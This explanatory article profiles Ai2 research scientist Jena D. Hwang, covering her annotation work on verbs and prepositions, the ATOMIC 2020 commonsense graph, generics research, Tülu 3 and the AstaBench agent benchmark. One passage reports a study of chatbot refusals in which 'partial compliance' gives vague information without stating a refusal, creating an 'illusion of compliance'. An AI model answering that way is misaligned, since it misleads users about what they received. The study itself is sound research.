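# Jena D. Hwang: her career and research, from computational linguistics to the Allen Institute for AI

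## Who is Jena D. Hwang, and what does she do now?

Jena D. Hwang is a linguist and research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. She works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She is interested in how people express meaning and how to write it down so that a program can reason with it. Most of her research at Ai2 has been about commonsense knowledge and moral norms. Since 2024 she has also co-written papers on training language models and on AI tools for scientists.

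### From Colorado to Seattle

Hwang earned her doctorate in linguistics and cognitive science at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2014 under Martha Palmer, a computational linguist known for large collections of text labelled for meaning. Her dissertation, on sentence patterns that describe someone making something move, won the 2015 Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize. The Cognitive Science Society and the Glushko-Samuelson Foundation award it for "outstanding, original and high impact scholarship" in cognitive science, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Da Cheong (Jena) Hwang*.

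She then held a postdoctoral post at the Center for Study of Indigenous Languages of the West, became a research associate at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and then joined Ai2. The year she joined is undocumented, but her papers with Ai2 colleagues go back to 2020, so she was probably there by then.

Hwang's linguistics and her later work are connected by annotation, which means labelling text by hand under written guidelines so that people and programs can use the labels. Annotators apply a set of tests to each sentence and pick a label from a fixed list, and the guidelines are meant to ensure that different annotators pick the same one. *A Curious Class of Adpositional Multiword Expressions in Korean* (Min, Han and colleagues, 2026), with Hwang as third author, shows how such guidelines are developed. It looks at Korean expressions that have several parts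 but work as one preposition, as "in front of" does in English. A program searched 515,000 Korean Wikipedia articles and returned about 3,500 candidate word stems, and the team checked the 300 most frequent by hand. To qualify, the verb part had to be unable to take most endings, take modifiers or serve as the main verb of a sentence. For example, the Korean for "a book about crabs" becomes unacceptable if "somewhat" is added to modify "about". Only twelve stems qualified, three of them under an exception because they can also be ordinary main verbs, and a further manual check found two more. The team could not leave the decision to the program because most of the 300 had the same surface form as the real cases.

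### Mosaic

At Ai2, Hwang joined Mosaic, a team working on commonsense knowledge and reasoning. Mosaic originated in a gift from Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who had set up Ai2. On 28 February 2018 he committed $125 million over three years to the institute, partly to launch a programme on common sense named Project Alexandria. In the announcement, PR Newswire's *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Pursue Common Sense for AI* (2018), Ai2's chief executive Oren Etzioni gave examples of questions that no deployed system could then answer reliably, such as whether socks put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow and how you can tell that a milk carton is full.

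GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Ai2 had hired Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, to run Alexandria. *Giving AI common sense* (2020), an article based on an interview with Choi, refers to the project she had led since 2018 as Mosaic. The shared leader, year and aim suggest that Alexandria was renamed Mosaic.

In an interview with Birchard (2019), *How to Advance Commonsense Artificial Intelligence*, Choi defined common sense as the practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations that most people share, such as knowing that food will spoil if you leave the fridge door open. Programs that learn from text have difficulty acquiring this knowledge because people seldom write down facts like a bicycle lock being harder than a teddy bear. One way round this is to infer such facts from how people use language. In Axios' *Yejin Choi*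 (2018), Choi gave the example that people talk of entering and leaving their houses, which implies that a house is bigger than a person. The other way is to ask large numbers of people for the missing facts and store them in a commonsense knowledge graph, a collection of triples that each link one event or thing to another through a relation. Choi planned to train a neural network on such a graph, so that other systems could use it as an external memory and learn new tasks from less data. Before doing this, she wanted a benchmark, a fixed test for measuring progress.

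Building such a graph is annotation on a very large scale. Someone has to decide which relations it should contain and whether a stranger's sentence fits one of them, so a linguist was useful to a team of computer scientists. The programme also moved beyond hand-collected facts. Ai2's overview of Mosaic includes a method for transferring commonsense knowledge from a large general model to a compact one, a dialogue dataset with over a million entries, and a system that asks clarifying questions about moral situations.

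Choi co-wrote most of what Hwang published between 2020 and 2023, and two other Ai2 researchers, Chandra Bhagavatula and Ronan Le Bras, were often co-authors too. Both worked with her on ATOMIC 2020, a commonsense knowledge graph, and on Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgements. Bhagavatula also worked with her on generics, which are general statements that tolerate exceptions, such as "birds fly". Maarten Sap, now at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with her on Delphi and on a 2020 collection of everyday social rules, and wrote with her again in 2025 about how chatbots refuse requests. On the linguistic side of her career, Hwang has published with Nathan Schneider of Georgetown University on prepositions and their Korean counterparts, most recently in the 2026 Korean paper.

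### Her position after Choi's departure

Choi left Ai2 in 2024. An Ai2 representative did not answer when GeekWire asked what that meant for Mosaic, and it is unclear what happened to the team afterward. Choi is now a professor and senior fellow at Stanford, and many of her recent papers have co-authors from the chip company NVIDIA.

Hwang stayed at Ai2, apparently in a different group. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, October 2025) lists her affiliation as "Asta Team, Allen Institute for AI". Asta is Ai2's AI research assistant for scientists. Two papers from February 2026, the Korean study and one on how people use Asta, also list her at Ai2. They are the latest dated evidence of her post.

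In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, and Peter Clark, one of Hwang's co-authors on *AstaBench*, became interim chief executive. GeekWire reported that Ai2 had about 200 staff at the time. At least ten former Ai2 people have joined Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's open language model. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* names ten, and Hwang is not among them. This is weak evidence that she stayed at Ai2, since more than ten may have joined Microsoft and she could have left for another employer.

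### Language models and tools for scientists

Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, has two entries under her name that take her well outside common sense and morals. The earlier is Tülu 3, of November 2024, on which she is fourteenth of 23 authors. It concerns post-training, the stage that turns a model which merely continues text into one that follows instructions. The recipe has three main steps:

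1. The model learns from worked examples of good answers.
2. It learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.
3. It practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and earns a reward only when the answer is right.

Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, the team produced models that beat Meta's own instruction-following versions and smaller commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team also released its data and code, while the commercial companies had kept theirs private. The second entry, DataDecide (April 2025), examines whether small, cheap training runs can predict which body of text will make the better large model.

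The 2025 study with Sap is closer to her older interests. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Hwang as fifth of eight authors, asked 480 people for a total of 3,840 judgements of chatbot answers to ambiguous requests. Each request came with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious. The answers ranged from flat refusal through explained refusal, redirection and partial compliance to full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, without stating a refusal. People liked full compliance best and partial compliance second, and partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusal. Motive made almost no difference to the ratings, but the participants were playing a part, and someone with a real grievance or a real need might react differently. Partial compliance is also less candid, because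 it creates what Zheng and colleagues describe as an illusion of compliance, and a user may not realise that the answer leaves something out.

*AstaBench* is the largest of the recent projects. It tests agents (programs in which a language model plans and uses tools over many steps) on scientific research. The suite has more than 2,400 problems in eleven benchmarks, which fall into four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying a project from idea to written report. Many of the literature problems come from real requests by Asta users. The agents can all use the same search tools, which return only papers from before a cut-off date, so that an agent doesn't score higher merely because it can search a better collection of papers.

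Programs check the answers in five of the benchmarks, and a language model grades the output against a rubric in the other six. Bragg and colleagues report a cost with every score, because an agent can often raise its accuracy by spending more to try a problem many times and take a majority vote. They calculate the cost from the agent's logged model use and a fixed price list, which keeps old and new results comparable when prices change. They also record whether an agent's code and model are open, and whether the agent used the standard tools.

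They ran 57 agents. Four of the results show the spread:

| Agent and model | Overall | Literature | Code | Data analysis | Whole project | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta v0, several models | 53.0% | 62.2% | 47.6% | 33.2% | 68.8% | $3.40 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 44.0% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 30.5% | 36.1% | $0.31 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 36.5% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 12.6% | $0.04 |
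| Smolagents Coder, Llama 4 Scout | 11.1% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 0.5% | $0.11 |

Asta v0 is Ai2's own agent, while ReAct is a simple, general design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. Asta v0's nine-point lead is less impressive than it looks, because the overall score is the average of four categories and the whole-project category alone accounts for about eight of the nine points. In that category, Asta v0 cost $12.57 per problem and ReAct cost 49 cents. ReAct scored higher on code. Asta v0 also used custom tools while ReAct used only the standard ones, so this comparison lacks the control that the suite was built to provide.

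Even the 68.8% overstates the agent's ability to finish a project, because it measures the share of steps completed. A project has about ten steps, and at 70% a step, the chance of completing all of them is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). The best rate Bragg and colleagues observed for whole projects was 5%, and they concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance. Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models these agents ran on, so the figures don't show the current limit.

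Unusually, the record includes Hwang's own role. The contribution statement lists her among nine people who worked on benchmarks and agents for summarising the literature and answering questions about it. Agents did best in this area. On 100 computer science questions requiring long answers with citations, three specialised tools (Ai2's Scholar QA and the commercial products Elicit and SciSpace) scored about 85% or higher, while ReAct with GPT-5 scored 79.8%. The specialised tools scored higher because their citations were better.

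*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, February 2026), a study of Asta's users, lists Hwang as one of twelve core contributors but does not specify what each one did. The team released 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions, from users who had agreed to share them between February and August 2025. The project again involved annotation, this time by a machine. People and a language model together drew up labels for what users want, how they phrase it and what conditions they set, and GPT-4.1 then applied the labels to 30,000 queries. Questions to Asta's report-writing tool averaged 37 words, against about five on Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine. Some users pasted in whole draft paragraphs or asked for a finished methods section. The most common style of query was still a few keywords,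 however, and this habit persisted among people who had used the tool more than ten times.

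## What did she study as a linguist?

Before joining Ai2, Hwang worked mainly on the meaning of words and constructions, which are sentence patterns that carry meaning beyond that of their words. Much of this work dealt with a practical problem in labelling verbs.

### Verbs outside their dictionary entries

The problem comes up in PropBank, a body of text in which annotators label verbs and other event words with their senses and semantic roles. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event, such as the doer or the thing moved. Linguists first look at how writers use a verb, then write an entry that lists its broad senses and the numbered roles for each. Arg0 is usually the doer and Arg1 the thing affected. Two annotators then use the entry to label each sentence independently, and a third person settles their disagreements. Programs trained on these sentences learn to find the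 roles in new text.

This works well when people use verbs in the expected ways, but not for a sentence like "Frank sneezed the tissue off the table", an example from the linguist Adele Goldberg. Sneezing normally has one participant, the sneezer, so an ordinary entry for "sneeze" has no role for a tissue or for a path off the table. English speakers still understand that Frank made the tissue move by sneezing. The verb gives only the manner, and the extra roles come from the sentence pattern, in which someone does something to an object and a phrase such as "off the table" gives the path. Linguists call this pattern the caused motion construction, and the theory that patterns can have meanings, as words do, is called Construction Grammar.

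An editor could add a new sense to the entry for "sneeze", but speakers keep using other verbs in new ways. In *Towards a Domain Independent Semantics*, Hwang, Nielsen and Palmer (2010) cited "blog him out of jail" from a blog and "He clocked the first pitch into center field" from writing about baseball. They also entered "They hissed him out of the university" into Google Translate, which returned Spanish meaning "They were whistling outside the university". When they replaced "hissed" with "threw", the translation was correct.

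### Light verbs and clinical notes

Sometimes a new entry does solve the problem. In "John took a brisk walk through the park", the word "took" adds little and "walk" names the event, so linguists call "take" a light verb here. The ordinary entry for "take" would treat the walk as a thing that John took. In *PropBank Annotation of Multilingual Light Verb Constructions* (2010), Hwang, the first author, and six colleagues worked out how to label such phrases in English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

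They tried and rejected two methods before settling on a third. At first, annotators gave the subject the role it has with the light verb and assumed that this role would also suit the noun. This fails for "Wu Shu-Chen would make another appearance in court", where she is the doer of "make" but has the Arg1 role in the entry for "appearance". Next, annotators gave the verb and the noun each a full set of roles, but this put some phrases in the wrong place. In a Chinese sentence that literally means "we are conducting a discussion regarding this issue", the last phrase attaches grammatically to "conduct" but belongs in meaning only to "discussion". Someone would have had to resolve such conflicts by hand.

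The final method treats the verb and noun as one event from the start:

1. An annotator identifies "took" as a light verb and "a brisk walk" as the phrase that names the event.
2. An annotator labels the roles for the whole combination. John is the doer, "brisk" is the manner and "through the park" is the direction.
3. A program joins the two words into a single unit, "took+walk", and keeps the roles from the previous step.

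Deciding which verbs are light is hard. Annotators asked whether the noun had a matching verb, as "lecture" does in "give a lecture". "Take charge" was difficult to classify because native speakers were uncomfortable using "charge" alone as a verb in that sense. "Issue a complaint" means about the same as "complain", but in "register a complaint" the verb seems to add something, and Hwang and colleagues knew of no reliable way to measure how much. They gave no agreement figures, so it is unclear how consistently annotators identified light verbs.

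Hwang also helped apply PropBank's labels to medical text. She co-wrote Albright and colleagues' 2013 paper *Towards comprehensive syntactic and semantic annotations of the clinical narrative*, for which annotators labelled clinical notes by hand. They marked sentence structure and medical concepts as well as PropBank roles. The collection has 13,091 sentences, with 127,606 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and 1,772 different event words. The team also built language-processing software for clinical text.

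### Finding caused motion

New entries are less useful for caused motion, because almost any verb might appear in the pattern. Hwang therefore trained a program to recognise the pattern whatever the verb. Under her definition, which follows Goldberg's, the sentence must have a subject, a verb, an object and a prepositional phrase, and it must mean that the subject directly causes the object to move along the path described by that phrase.

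Grammar alone can't identify sentences about making something move along a path. In "We saw the bird in the shopping mall", "in the shopping mall" tells us where the seeing happened. "Jen took the highway into Pennsylvania" includes a path, but Jen doesn't make the highway move along it.

For the 2010 pilot, Hwang and colleagues labelled 1,800 examples from the *Wall Street Journal* by hand and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on three quarters of them. They tested it on the rest using the F-score, which combines precision (the share of the program's picks that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct cases that it finds) and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.624 using only the verb, 0.729 using only the preposition, and 0.866 using all the clues together.

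The test also included 92 examples with verbs that were absent from the training data, and performance on these was no worse. This is the most important result for sentences like Frank's, but the evidence for it is thin. Recall on these examples changes in steps of four percentage points, which implies that only about 25 of them were really caused motion.

Her dissertation, which the University of Colorado Boulder lists as *Identification and Representation of Caused Motion Constructions*, is about the same pattern. In the year she finished it, Hwang, Zaenen and Palmer (2014), in *Criteria for Identifying and Annotating Caused Motion Constructions in Corpus Data*, refined the labelling criteria through repeated rounds of annotation. They distinguished four types:

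- **Displacement:** something changes place, literally or figuratively, as in "The market tilted the economy into recession".
- **Change of scale:** a value goes up or down, as in "Torrential rains raised the water level to 500ft".
- **Change of possession:** something gets a new owner, as in "John gave a book to Mary".
- **Change of state:** something gets a new property, as in "I smashed the vase into pieces".

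The annotators applied these criteria to 20,809 examples from the *Wall Street Journal*, weblogs and broadcast news, and labeled about one in six as caused motion. In *Identification of Caused Motion Constructions* (2015), Hwang and Palmer then trained a new classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. The table gives its F-scores, and the last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other on the same scale.

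| Text | Share that is caused motion | Verb only | Verb and preposition | All clues | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 14.8% | 0.466 | 0.748 | 0.758 | 0.667 |
| Weblogs | 29.2% | 0.641 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.764 |
| Broadcast news | 18.6% | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.606 |

The agreement figures show that people often disagreed about the construction even with detailed criteria. Hwang and Palmer described human agreement as the best performance one could realistically expect, but their classifier exceeded it on all three kinds of text. This is possible because two annotators can make different mistakes, while a program trained and scored on one settled set of labels can learn the regularities in that set.

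The classifier also relied on people to annotate verb senses by hand, and the team used hand-checked sentence structures to select the examples. A program working on raw text would have to predict both, so it would probably do worse. Hwang and Palmer proposed testing automatically obtained clues next.

The *Wall Street Journal* score was lower than the pilot's, at least partly because the sentences were harder. The pilot had left out passives, questions, relative clauses and some other complex forms, which made up more than half of the new data. Caused motion was also rarer in the new data. In a further experiment, Hwang and Palmer excluded 25 common verbs that never appeared in the construction, such as "be" and "have", and discarded some of the negative examples from the training data. Discarding those examples raised the score from 0.753 to 0.818, mostly because the classifier missed fewer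 cases.

Caused motion has since been used to test large language models. In *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction*, Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze devised a test that replaces the unusual verb with an ordinary verb of motion. Most of the models they tried had difficulty with the movement the construction adds. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

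### Two labels for one preposition

Adding the preposition to the verb raised the classifier's *Wall Street Journal* score by 0.28, and all the other clues together added only 0.01. Prepositions are hard to label, though, because the common ones have many uses. "At" gives a location in "at 123 Main St.", a time in "at 7pm" and the cause of a reaction in "She laughed at my acting".

Hwang had already worked on this problem with Nathan Schneider and other colleagues. They developed a set of 75 broad labels, and annotators assigned one to each of the 4,250 prepositions in 55,000 words of online reviews. She returned to the scheme at IHMC, the Florida institute, where she also worked on DISCERN (2016), a project on detecting events in text, and SPLAIN, a project on explaining cybersecurity warnings.

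Hwang, Bhatia and colleagues argued in *Double Trouble* (2017) that one label is often not enough. In "I read about the strategy", the strategy is clearly the topic. In "I cared about the strategy", it is still a topic of thought, but also the stimulus, the thing that prompts an emotion. Annotators had been inconsistent on such cases, so the old guidelines told them to use Topic for communication and higher-level thinking but not for emotion. Hwang and her co-authors came to consider this rule artificial and hard to explain to annotators.

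Their solution was to give each use of a preposition two labels from the same list. The scene role is the part the phrase plays in the event or situation, and the function is what the preposition itself expresses. In "cared about the strategy", the scene role is Stimulus and the function is Topic, while in "read about the strategy" both are Topic. The difference between the two labels records the speaker's construal, or how the speaker chooses to present the situation.

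Jobs are a good example. In "work at a company", the company is an employer, but "at" presents it as a place. Hwang, Bhatia and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with Construals in Broad-Coverage Semantic Annotation of Adpositions*, analysed several phrases of this kind from the reviews. All of them have the scene role ProfessionalAspect, which covers relations between employers and employees or between businesses and clients:

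| Phrase | Function of the preposition |
|---|---|
| "Dr. Strzalka at Flagship CVTS" | Location |
| "worked for a record label" | Beneficiary |
| "Nigel from Nidd Design" | Source |
| "employees of this store" | Possessor |

If annotators could choose only one label, using ProfessionalAspect for all four phrases would hide the differences between the prepositions, while using the labels in the right-hand column would hide the fact that all four describe a professional relationship. Hwang and her colleagues separated the situation from the preposition, much as she separated what the verb contributes from what the sentence pattern contributes in her caused motion work. They credited Construction Grammar with the idea that different levels of a sentence can each add meaning.

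The team's pilot annotations in Hebrew, Hindi and Korean strengthened the case, because several labels often seemed to fit the same word. In Hindi, "Bipasha's anger" marks Bipasha as a possessor, although she is the person who feels the anger. Hebrew marks the person in pain in "My head hurts" the same way it marks a recipient. With two labels, an annotator can record that both people are experiencers and also how each language presents them.

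The second label gives annotators more work, because they must make two decisions about every preposition. But Hwang and colleagues expected to need only about 50 labels, a third fewer than before, because pairs can express distinctions that had previously needed their own labels. When they published *Double Trouble*, they had started annotating in several languages but had not yet tested automatic labelling, so their argument rested on well-chosen examples and pilots, without a measured gain in accuracy.

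### Korean postpositions

Korean has postpositions, which attach to the end of a noun phrase. They serve many of the functions of English prepositions, but some of them also act as conjunctions or mark the topic of a sentence. A 2020 paper by Hwang (first author), Hanwool Choe, Na-Rae Han and Schneider applied the labelling scheme to Korean. It covered single postpositions but not expressions with several parts.

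Min and colleagues studied these longer expressions in February 2026. They searched Korean Wikipedia, checked the results by hand and listed 14 verb-based postpositions, with meanings such as "about", "through", "due to", "towards" and "compared to". Each consists of a postposition, a stem and a form of the suffix *-hata*, which turns the stem into a verb. In the expression for "about", these parts are *-ey*, *kwan* and *-han*.

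The expressions are easy to confuse with light verbs because *hata* can also be a separate verb meaning "do", as in the Korean for "take a stroll". Min and colleagues distinguished them by removing *hata* and checking whether the remainder could stand alone. *Sanchayk*, "stroll", is an ordinary noun, so "a park stroll" is still good Korean. But *kwan*, from one of the prepositional expressions, can't appear by itself, like "fer" in the English words "refer" and "confer". Changing the ending can also remove the prepositional meaning. *Tayhan* is part of an expression for "about", but its past-tense form takes a different postposition and means "treated".

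The list covers only expressions with *-hata*, so it leaves out *-ey ttalumyen*, "according to", which comes from the verb "follow". Legal Korean often uses an ending that the study did not cover. The software that split the words into parts made mistakes, so the team left its frequency counts out of the paper. They proposed guidelines for annotating the expressions within PARSEME, an international framework for multiword expressions, and left the annotation of a full body of Korean text to future work.

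## What did she contribute to work on commonsense knowledge?

Hwang's central work on common sense is the knowledge graph ATOMIC 2020. She is the first author of the paper on it, to which Chandra Bhagavatula contributed equally. In later papers, she and her colleagues used language models to generate commonsense knowledge and studied how models handle generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions.

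### A graph of everyday facts

Each triple in the graph consists of a head, a relation and a tail. For example, the relation xWant links the event "X runs out of steam", where X is any person, to "to get some energy". This means that someone who runs out of steam will want to get some energy. Other relations link the same event to what X must have done first ("do something tiring") and to what could prevent it ("drinks too much coffee").

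Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, collected 1.33 million triples with 23 relations. They cover three kinds of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | Relations | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical things | 7 | 208,000 | bread → ObjectUse → make french toast |
| Events | 7 | 199,000 | X runs out of steam → HinderedBy → drinks too much coffee |
| Social interaction | 9 | 924,000 | X votes for Y → oReact (how Y feels) → grateful |

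Most of the social triples came from the original ATOMIC, a smaller graph that Maarten Sap, Yejin Choi and others published in 2019. The team also took 172,000 triples from ConceptNet, an older graph, and left out dictionary facts such as synonyms because language models already produce those easily. Crowd workers wrote most of the rest. They listed ordinary and odd uses for objects, such as holding popcorn in a popcorn bucket or wearing it as a hat, and possible obstacles to a goal, such as a cat allergy for someone who wants to adopt a cat.

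To compare the graphs, workers judged 3,000 random triples from each. They accepted 91.3% of those from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from the original ATOMIC and 88.6% from ConceptNet. They accepted only 41.7% from TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million triples that a program had extracted from web text. ATOMIC 2020's lead over the original was not statistically significant, so its main improvement was in the range of knowledge it covered. Even so, it contained just under half of ConceptNet's commonsense triples. Hwang and her co-authors argued that no handmade graph would ever cover every situation a program might encounter, and they proposed judging a graph by what a language model can learn from it.

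### Training a model on the graph

For this they used COMET, a method that Antoine Bosselut, Choi and others had introduced in 2019. COMET takes a language model already trained on ordinary text and trains it further to generate the tail of each triple from its head and relation. The model can then complete triples about events that are not in the graph. For example, given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, it might generate "have energy".

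The team tested this on 5,000 triples whose heads were absent from the training data. Workers accepted 84.5% of the tails from a COMET model based on BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They accepted 73.0% from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 430 times as many. But the COMET model was trained for this task, while GPT-3 was only given a few examples in its prompt. The effect of training is clearer with GPT-2 XL, which the team tested both ways. Workers accepted 36.6% of its tails without training on the graph and 72.5% with it.

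It is less clear whether the models learned new facts from the graph or learned to express facts they had already absorbed from text. Hwang and colleagues thought the second explanation possible, since the models did well on events they had not seen in training. If it is right, people might not need to write such facts down.

### Generating the graph with a model

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, tried getting the triples from GPT-3 itself. Hwang was fourth of nine authors. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Here the large model passes on its knowledge as text, which people can read and check. The method has four steps:

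1. GPT-3 receives ten sample events from ATOMIC 2020 at a time and generates more like them, 165,000 in all.
2. A smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 generates ten tails for each event and each of seven relations, all about causes and effects. Without duplicates, this gives 6.46 million triples.
3. People judge 10,000 of the triples, and a classifier called the critic learns to predict their verdicts. It then filters out bad triples, such as one in which X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.
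4. GPT-2 XL trains on the triples that remain and becomes a new COMET model, the "student".

West and colleagues compared the results with the part of ATOMIC 2020 that uses the same seven relations:

| Source of the triples | Number | Accepted by human judges | Accepted from a GPT-2 XL trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ATOMIC 2020) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
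| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

Without the critic, GPT-3's triples were worse than the human-written ones, but with the critic at its strictest setting they were almost ten points better and still four times as numerous. All three student models also beat GPT-3, which scored 73.3% on the same test. The team estimated that generating the triples cost $6,000, compared with at least $40,000 for the human-written ones.

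The method still relied on human-authored knowledge, although West and colleagues described it as needing none. The sample events and other examples in GPT-3's prompts came from the handmade graph, and the critic learned from human judgements. The method did show that people can write a few good examples and check the output instead of writing hundreds of thousands of triples. It was not tested on physical knowledge, since none of the seven relations deals with objects.

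### Generics

Because GPT-3 was expensive and closed, the next project, *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), instead generated generics with GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth of the size. GPT-2 XL tends to ramble, so the team kept its sentences short by giving it openings such as "A bicycle has" and allowing at most one function word (such as "in" or "of") and no connectives such as "although". A critic then removed the false sentences, and the model trained on its own best ones before generating more. Over three rounds, the share of valid sentences before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then 62%.

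After a critic filtered GPT-2 XL's sentences, human judges accepted over 90% of them, compared with 82% of GPT-3's unfiltered sentences. Bhagavatula and colleagues concluded that "scale is not the only way". But judges accepted only 62% of GPT-2 XL's sentences without filtering, so the critic explains its lead over GPT-3. GPT-3 had also suggested many of the concepts that the sentences were about. A side experiment supports the conclusion better. A small version of GPT-3 with extra training on human feedback produced 60.6% valid generics, compared with 53.3% for a much larger version without this training. The large version reached 81.9% with the training, so size also helped.

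A program that treats generics, such as "birds can fly", as strict rules can draw false conclusions. Given that Polly is a penguin, it will conclude that Polly can fly. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, therefore built a system to generate both instantiations, where the generic holds ("owls can fly"), and exceptions, where it doesn't ("penguins can't fly"). They produced about 19,000 examples for 653 generics. Exceptions were much harder to generate, with 63% of the system's top-ranked exceptions valid, compared with 91% of its top-ranked instantiations. GPT-3 scored 52% on exceptions and 76% on instantiations.

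The project also exposed a problem with natural language inference, a standard task in which a program decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Programs tended to label "penguins can't fly" as contradicting "birds can fly". Both sentences are true, so the right label is neutral. But "neutral" also covers sentences whose truth is unknown, such as "Tweety can fly", so the three labels cannot identify a sentence as an exception.

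*Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024), on which Hwang was third of five authors, revised the definitions. The earlier system had accepted some odd exceptions, such as that birds can't fly above 20,000 feet. The new one took emphasis into account. Stressing the first word in "BIRDS can fly" contrasts birds with other animals, so the exceptions are other things that fly, such as bats. The team generated about 370,000 examples for some 17,000 generics and used them to test whether language models overgeneralise as people do.

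People often accept "all ducks lay eggs" because the generic "ducks lay eggs" sounds true. In earlier psychology experiments they did so about half the time, and on almost 20% of trials even when they had just agreed that male ducks don't lay eggs. To look for the same error in language models, the team asked each model for the five best words to put before a generic and counted how often "all" or "every" appeared. Depending on the model, this happened for under 10% to over 90% of the generics. Mentioning an exception made it less common in GPT-4 but more common in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. This test is loose, since a model can list "all" among five options without treating the resulting sentence as true. In a second test, with yes-or-no questions, the GPT models usually gave the correct answers, rejecting the "all" sentence and accepting the exception, but they still made the error in some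 cases.

The models also treated generics as rules when drawing conclusions. On questions such as whether a Yeb (an invented word) must have horns, given that sheep have horns and a Yeb is a sheep, GPT-4 answered yes 98.5% of the time. This doesn't follow, because some sheep have no horns. When the prompt mentioned sheep whose horns had been removed, GPT-4's figure fell to 73% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 89% to 12%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower figure may reflect correct reasoning that the conclusion didn't follow, or an assumption that the Yeb was one of the hornless sheep.

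### Cartoons

Hwang was third of eight authors on *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022). The paper used 14 years of the *New Yorker* caption contest to test models on three tasks: picking the right caption for a cartoon out of five, picking the better of two captions, and explaining the joke. Jokes rely on unstated knowledge. One cartoon shows people with enormous coffee mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, you have to realise that such a mug would need a great deal of milk.

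On the first task, the best model working from the images scored 62%, against 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 84.5% when given written descriptions of the cartoons. On the second, GPT-4 matched the crowd's preferences less often than people did (73% against 84%), but it predicted the magazine editors' choices slightly better (68% against 65%). The human figures come from only three people, two of whom co-wrote the study. On the third task, judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of pairs. These results cover models from 2023 and earlier, so they don't show how well current models understand cartoons.

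### Do newer models still need a graph?

The same caution applies to every score above. A small model trained on ATOMIC 2020 outperformed GPT-3 in 2020, but that is little evidence of how it would compare with the far stronger models of late 2026.

West and colleagues weakened the case for handmade graphs in 2021. If a model can generate better triples than people, a program can get facts from a model as it needs them, and researchers now do this. In *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, generate the relevant commonsense statements before classifying how two sentences are related. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) takes its types of relation from ATOMIC but uses a language model to generate the knowledge for each turn of a conversation. ATOMIC remains useful there as a list of what to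 ask about an event, such as what someone wanted, what they needed first and how others will react.

Missing facts may no longer be the main problem for language models. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy, and the best of eight frontier models answered 80.3% correctly. The paper attributes the errors to shortcuts that usually work, not to a lack of knowledge about the world. If that is right, giving a model the same facts again in a graph would help only by prompting the model to use them.

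Recent evidence also favours graphs. *MMCOMET* (2026) adds images to ATOMIC 2020, giving nearly a million triples with pictures. On tasks that combine images and text, this knowledge helped more than text-only knowledge or knowledge generated by a language model, especially when the task required reasoning. Some of the gain must come from the pictures, since the text-only version did worse. The system also skips the graph when it predicts that the extra knowledge won't help. Researchers also continue to copy ATOMIC's structure. *PCoKG* (2026), a study of how personality affects commonsense inferences, describes later graphs of this kind for Chinese conversation and for emotions.

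Newer models also haven't always scored higher on common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 75.7, while an older version of GPT-4 scored 80.6. High scores can also mislead. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work on HellaSwag, a popular commonsense test, where models often chose the same answer even after researchers replaced the question with irrelevant text. These results weaken the claim that making models larger has solved common sense, but they don't show that a knowledge graph would do better.

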